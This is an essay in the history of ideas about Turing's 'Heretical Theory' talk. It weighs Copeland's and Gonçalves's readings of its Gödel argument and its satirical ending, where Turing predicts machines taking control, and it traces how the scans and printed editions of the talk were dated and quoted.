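In the *Mind* paper, Turing's short answer was that nobody had proved the human intellect to be free of such limits. He was not satisfied with this and added that people often give wrong answers too. The theorem restricts only machines that never make mistakes, and he had written in 1948 that intelligence does not require infallibility. Copeland traces the idea back to Turing's 1945 design for a computer, where Turing suggested that a machine could show intelligence if it risked "occasional serious mistakes". Copeland thinks Turing was referring to searches guided by rules of thumb, which he knew from the bombe, his wartime codebreaking machine.

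Copeland then goes further than Turing does in the talk. Because Turing turns to learning soon after he has dealt with Gödel, Copeland suggests that he saw learning as what ultimately defeats the objection. The process would work like this:

1. A machine that uses one method of proof gives a wrong answer.
2. A human tutor gives it a better method, or it finds one for itself, perhaps with the help of the random element.
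3. It replaces its old method, and so becomes in effect a different Turing machine.
4. By repeating this, it passes through a series of machines that can prove more and more.

In support, Copeland cites a letter from about 1940 in which Turing told Newman that choosing a suitable machine could bring provability as close to truth as one liked.

Copeland says only that the order of topics "perhaps indicates" this view, and he is right to be cautious. Turing introduces learning in the talk for another reason, to correct a machine that does well on tests but keeps making the same sort of mistake. The view also has a logical difficulty, because a machine that changes its methods by fixed rules is still a single machine if one counts the rules as part of it, and Gödel's theorem applies to it as long as it never errs. A human tutor could supply methods from outside, but Lucas could then reply that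 the improvement came from the human.

The freedom to make mistakes therefore answers the objection. Learning makes a fallible machine worth having by letting it correct some of its mistakes.

Copeland also argues that the objection, if sound, would rule out many other kinds of machine as models of the mind, including imaginary "oracle machines" that can solve some problems no ordinary computer can. It is hard to see what scientific account of the mind would then be left. Penrose accepts that his argument applies very widely and concludes that the mind is "something very mysterious". The objection's wide scope doesn't refute it, but does make it harder to accept.

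### Comic strip or satire

Copeland discusses the ending of the talk in a single paragraph. He calls Turing's vision of machines taking control "now hackneyed" and adds, "No doubt this is comic-strip stuff." But he then credits Turing with a "profound grasp" of the universal machine's potential at a time when the few existing computers were tiny and could do only the simplest tasks.

Gonçalves quotes this passage in his 2023 article but leaves out the sentence beginning "Nevertheless". He then says that Copeland seems to suggest reading Turing's remarks as "childish comedy". This is unfair to Copeland, because the omitted sentence is a compliment and "comic-strip stuff" more naturally means lurid science fiction than a joke.

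Gonçalves reads the ending as satire with a serious point, aimed at intellectuals who would resist intelligent machines to protect their own position. His best evidence comes from Turing's earlier writings. In the 1947 London lecture, Turing divided the people who would work with a computer into "masters", who planned its work, and "servants", who fed it with cards. He expected the machine to take over both jobs in time, but warned that the masters might refuse to let this happen and defend themselves with "well chosen gibberish". In 1948 he wrote that intellectual people had more to lose than others by admitting that machines could rival them, and made a similar point in 1950. He continues this complaint in the talk when he mentions intellectuals who fear for their jobs.

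Gonçalves also describes a newspaper dispute that may bear on the talk's ending more directly than he says. In June 1949 Turing told *The Times* that he saw no reason why a machine should not eventually compete with people in any intellectual field, and he did not rule out machines writing sonnets. Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk, wrote to the paper that people might have to guard themselves, "like Butler's Erewhonians", against hostile machines. Turing ends the talk by mentioning religious opposition and then *Erewhon*, so he may have been adapting a critic's comparison for his own purposes. But Turing didn't need Trethowan to suggest the book. His mother recalled that he was particularly fond of it in his youth, and his friend Furbank published a study of Butler in 1948.

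Turing's forecast can be serious even though its source is satirical. In *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024), Gonçalves quotes the American mathematician Claude Shannon, who found Butler's chapters on machines "disturbingly prophetic". *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) also presents Turing as a serious social critic, who feared that people in power would undermine intelligent machines to stay dominant.

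Gonçalves is less convincing when he argues that Turing's machines would help distribute power because individuals would educate them. The talk does include an individual schoolmaster, but Turing says the machines would take control, which is not the same as sharing power more equally. Turing also writes of "our feeble powers", which covers everyone, not just intellectuals.

Gonçalves and Copeland disagree less than Gonçalves suggests, since both think Turing believed such machines were possible. Copeland values the ending as a sign of how well Turing understood computers, while Gonçalves values it as an attack on a social class. Turing could have intended both, because he pokes fun at the intellectuals in the same paragraph where he predicts that the machines will outstrip us.

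### The scans at King's

Scholars could make these comparisons more easily once Turing's papers were online, but accounts differ on when that happened. Hodges, in *Alan Turing Archives and Photographs*, says the Turing Digital Archive has been available since June 2000 and that Swinton showed it to guests on 24 June. King's College, Cambridge, says it was created in 2004.

Both dates can be right if the site began as a trial. According to the University of Southampton's *Turing Archive Project* page, the work ran from August 1999 to July 2000 and the team put about 800 items online. *Digitising the Turing Archive* (Hall, Hughes and colleagues, 2000) reports 786 scanned files and a test site with about a third of the available material. If those files were that third, the whole collection would have come to about 2,400 files, fairly close to the nearly 3,000 images that King's now counts.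 By August 2004, a notice on Earlham College's website, *Turing Digital Archive* (2004), was recommending the archive as a searchable public collection.

King's therefore seems to date the archive from the fuller site, and Hodges from the trial. But in the abstract for a June 2023 talk, the college's archivist Patricia McGuire counted "nearly 25 years" of the digital archive, which dates it from the pilot project (McGuire (2023), in *The Turing Digital Archive*). It is not known whether the trial included the Heretical Theory talk, so scans of the talk could have gone online in 2000 or with the fuller site.

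Hall and colleagues scanned almost everything in colour so that researchers could distinguish different inks and corrections. This helps with the talk because its most important variant is a handwritten insertion. But they stored the pages as images, and they doubted that automatic text recognition would be worthwhile for hand-corrected typescripts. A web search for a sentence from the talk was therefore more likely to find a printed version than the scans. To find the scans, a reader had to know the title or browse the catalogue.

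King's renovated the site in 2022, putting images in a more natural reading order and restoring some pages that the old site had left out by mistake.

### Anthologies and online copies

Hodges's website is a good guide to where Turing's writings have appeared. In *Alan Turing's Scientific Papers*, Hodges confirms that the Collected Works left out the talk, along with the scripts of the May 1951 broadcast and the January 1952 discussion, but included the 1947 lecture to mathematicians. It looks as if the editor left out Turing's popular talks as a group rather than objecting to this one in particular.

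The same listing shows that early publication did little to make the talk known. The talk was published nine years before the 1948 report and 27 years before the 1947 lecture. But the report appeared in a collection of papers on cybernetics in 1968 and in *Machine Intelligence 5*, with an introduction by Michie, in 1969. People working on artificial intelligence were much more likely to see the report in those books than to see the talk in the biography of Turing by his mother.

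The Collected Works left out the talk, and few people could have bought them anyway. Hodges complains that the volumes cost over $100 each and that "even libraries could not afford them". He recommends a more accessible 944-page anthology from 2013, *Alan Turing: His Work and Impact*, edited by S. Barry Cooper and Jan van Leeuwen. Its publisher, Elsevier, advertises it as a selection from the Collected Works with expert commentaries, but the editors added the talk. Hodges notes that the book has many commentaries on the 1948 report and the *Mind* paper, but says only that the talk is printed there.

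He is cooler about *The Essential Turing*. He calls Copeland's selection and comments "controversial" and refers readers to his own critical review.

In his entry for the talk, Hodges omits the 1996 printing, as Copeland does, so a reader who relied on either would not know it existed. Hodges also describes the scan as "the original Turing typescript", although Copeland found the label "Typist's Typescript" on the copy he used from that file.

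The 1996 text is easy to find online because Fermat's Library, a website of annotated scientific papers, has a copy. The 2004 text is also online, in a complete copy of *The Essential Turing* on the computer science website of Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. The searchable text of that copy has errors such as "suYcient" for "sufficient", but none in the last paragraph of the talk, so people can copy the ending without correcting it.

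### Which text people quote

Editions differ in whether the sentence about what the intellectuals would do includes the words "trying to understand what the machines were trying to say". A quotation from the ending therefore shows which edition a writer used only if it includes that sentence.

Gonçalves quotes the whole paragraph with those words, so he follows the 2004 text. He also puts *Erewhon* in quotation marks, as Copeland does, and cites Copeland's page. But he removes the square brackets around the phrase, and his only brackets enclose a word he added, "intelligent". Removing them keeps readers from mistaking Turing's words for an editor's, but it also hides the handwritten correction. Quotewise, a website that collects quotations, also has the 2004 wording without the brackets.

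Two quotations are too few to show which text most people use, but the 2004 wording has the advantage of appearing in a well-known book and, in full, in Gonçalves's article, which is free to read.

The date of the talk has become more definite with repetition. Copeland dates it "c.1951" in the heading of his edition. Gonçalves keeps the "c." in his first citation but drops it in his prose, and he inserts "his 1951 BBC broadcast" in brackets when he quotes Copeland on the ending. Fermat's Library dates the talk to 1951, although the 1996 text it reproduces has no date.
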